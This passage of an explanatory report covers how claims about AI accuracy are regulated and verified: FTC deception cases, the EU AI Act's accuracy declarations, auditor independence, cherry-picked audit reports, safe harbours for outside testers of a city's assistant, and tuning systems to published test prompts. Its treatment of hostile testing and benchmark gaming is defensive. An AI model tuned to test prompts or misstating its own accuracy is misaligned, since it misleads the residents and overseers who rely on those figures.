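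The FTC describes IntelliVision's claims as false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Air AI settled in March 2026, according to Mealey's *FTC, AirAI Entities Reach Agreement Over Misrepresentation Claims* (2026), and the FTC suspended most of the judgment because the company and its operators couldn't pay. The FTC (2026) finalised the orders against Cox Media Group and the two other firms on 27 August. The agency alleged that their service never listened to anyone and resold email lists. A regulator doesn't need statistics to refute a claim that a service listens to people. A published accuracy rate is harder to challenge, since the regulator has to test the product on the right cases or show that the company didn't.

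Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) counts more than a dozen FTC cases over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities in 2025, and many recent ones concern claims made to other businesses. A vendor that sold the city its assistant by citing a misleading pass rate could therefore face action. The city is a less likely target, because these laws deal with trade and the city gives residents free advice.

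The FTC has become more cautious in other respects. According to DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because possible misuse by customers was not enough to make the tool unlawful. But it still targets claims about performance. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the FTC, presents the Workado and IntelliVision cases, among others, as applications of long-standing rules on deception to a new technology.

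In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. Under the proposal, a company could deceive customers by misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are, though wrong answers alone would not break the law. A company could reduce the risk of deceiving people by disclosing, outside the fine print, that its system puts other aims ahead of accuracy. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reports that comments closed on 31 July with no date for a final version, and that the agency has no test for telling an honest mistake from deliberate steering. The lack of a test matters less for a published accuracy rate, because a reviewer can show that a claimed 98% is wrong without knowing why the system fails.

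### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

Under the consumer laws above, an operator that publishes no score has no figure to defend. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare one. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state the accuracy levels and relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels.

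The Act doesn't set a minimum percentage or specify a metric. A provider might declare 95% citation precision and omit recall, though a regulator could argue that recall is also "relevant" if half the claims have no source. Whether the provider must also report recall will depend largely on technical standards and on how strictly authorities interpret "relevant".

Two groups of systems are high-risk: AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, and AI for listed uses in areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and public benefits. Some minor tasks within the listed uses are exempt. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits. If the city were in the EU, the list would probably cover an assistant that took a tenant's details and recommended whether to grant the supplement, but probably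 not one that only explained the residence rule. The city could be the provider of the first kind of assistant if it had commissioned it and ran it under its own name.

These duties don't apply yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

Even then, no independent auditor will check most declared figures in advance. Providers assess their own compliance for nearly all the listed uses, and outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems. Authorities can demand the technical documentation and, where necessary, the test data. Residents have no such right, although the Act provides for a public database where providers register most systems for the listed uses and include their instructions. A welfare charity could read the declared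 accuracy there but couldn't recalculate it.

Recent American state laws on outside evaluation mostly apply to the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to developers of such models. Neither law covers a city just because its assistant runs on one of those models, and neither requires anyone to audit the assistant's citations.

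A Texas law in force since January 2026 applies to companies that deploy AI systems as well as those that develop them. If someone complains of a violation, the attorney general can ask the company for the metrics it uses to evaluate the system's performance. But the law mainly bans particular intentional harms, so an exaggerated citation score alone would fall under the consumer protection rules used against Pieces.

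### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Under the Texas assurance, Pieces could hire the auditor itself. This is normal in financial auditing too, and it is often the only way to pay for the work, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The city could reduce this incentive by having the council, rather than the department that runs the assistant, choose the auditor, and by agreeing on a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

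Who pays an auditor may matter less than who decides whether the report is published. Suppose the city hires three auditors, each of whom tests 50 fresh prompts, and reserves the right to choose which reports to release. If the assistant's true pass rate is 95%, each auditor has about a 28% chance of finding 49 or 50 passes. The chance that at least one auditor does is 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%. The city could then advertise an independently verified 98%, even though every auditor reported accurately. To prevent this, the contract should commit the city to publishing every report, or at least a list of all the audits it commissioned.

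An auditor also needs control over the questions. Workado's tool might have passed an audit confined to academic essays. Operators have useful knowledge of what customers ask, as Thomson Reuters argued about its legal research tools. They should be able to propose questions and correct factual mistakes in a draft report, but not veto questions or delay the report indefinitely. If the city and the auditor disagree about whether a prompt is realistic, the report can give the result with and without it.

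A reviewer can be independent of the operator and still have a stake in the result. A rival vendor might choose the questions the city's assistant answers worst, and Oumi advertised its own platform when it reported its tests of Google's summaries. Reviewers should disclose such interests and, more usefully, release enough detail for others to repeat the test.

### Protection for outside testers

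Researchers, journalists and charities who test without a contract choose their own questions and can publish what they find. But a service's terms may forbid hostile testing, and the operator may close the testers' accounts or threaten to sue. Trying to get past access controls may also break laws against computer intrusion. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal computer intrusion law. That policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and it may not cover testing a chatbot for bad advice instead of security flaws.

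An operator can remove much of this risk with a written promise, often called a safe harbour. The city could promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts, and give an address for reporting faults. It would also have to set limits, such as requiring testers to use only their own accounts and to stop as soon as they see another person's data. Better still, the city could offer a copy of the assistant that contains only records of invented residents, so that a successful attack would expose nobody. The promise wouldn't bind prosecutors or the model's supplier. The supplier might suspend the city's access after seeing a burst of hostile prompts, so the city should get its agreement first.

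A legal safe harbour doesn't help people who can't get access. Thomson Reuters, for example, at first denied Magesh and colleagues access to its Westlaw tool, which it could do without suing them. Public buyers have some power here, because a city can refuse to sign a contract that forbids independent testing or publishing the results.

### Operators' reasons for secrecy

Operators have good reasons to withhold some material. If the city published its four failed prompts before fixing the fault, attackers could use them. Exact filter rules carry a similar risk and may also be a supplier's trade secret. The city can share both with a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement and publish the failed prompts once it has fixed the fault. The agreement should protect the filter rules without restricting what the reviewer may conclude.

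Personal data is a stronger reason to withhold records. Pieces couldn't have published the hospital records behind its summaries, and a patient or benefits claimant can sometimes be recognised even after their name is removed. A reviewer may need to see some of these records under supervision, but the public doesn't. For each type of failure, the city could publish invented examples, clearly labelled as such, and the number of real cases.

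Published test prompts also lose their value, because engineers and model developers can tune their systems to them. The city could keep the current set private and publish it when a new one replaces it. Before running a test, the city could also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompts, a short string calculated from the file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash, so once the prompts are public, anyone can confirm that the city didn't alter them after seeing the results. The hash wouldn't show whether engineers had tuned the assistant to the prompts, or whether the city had prepared ten sets and revealed only the one with the best results. To rule out such selective reporting, the city would have to register every set with an outsider in advance.

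These arguments justify withholding particular prompts, records and filter rules, but not the definition of a metric, the number of cases, the exclusions, the version tested or the grader's measured error rates. Publishing those last five details doesn't expose any resident and gives an attacker very little help. An operator that can't provide them probably doesn't have enough evidence to advertise the score.
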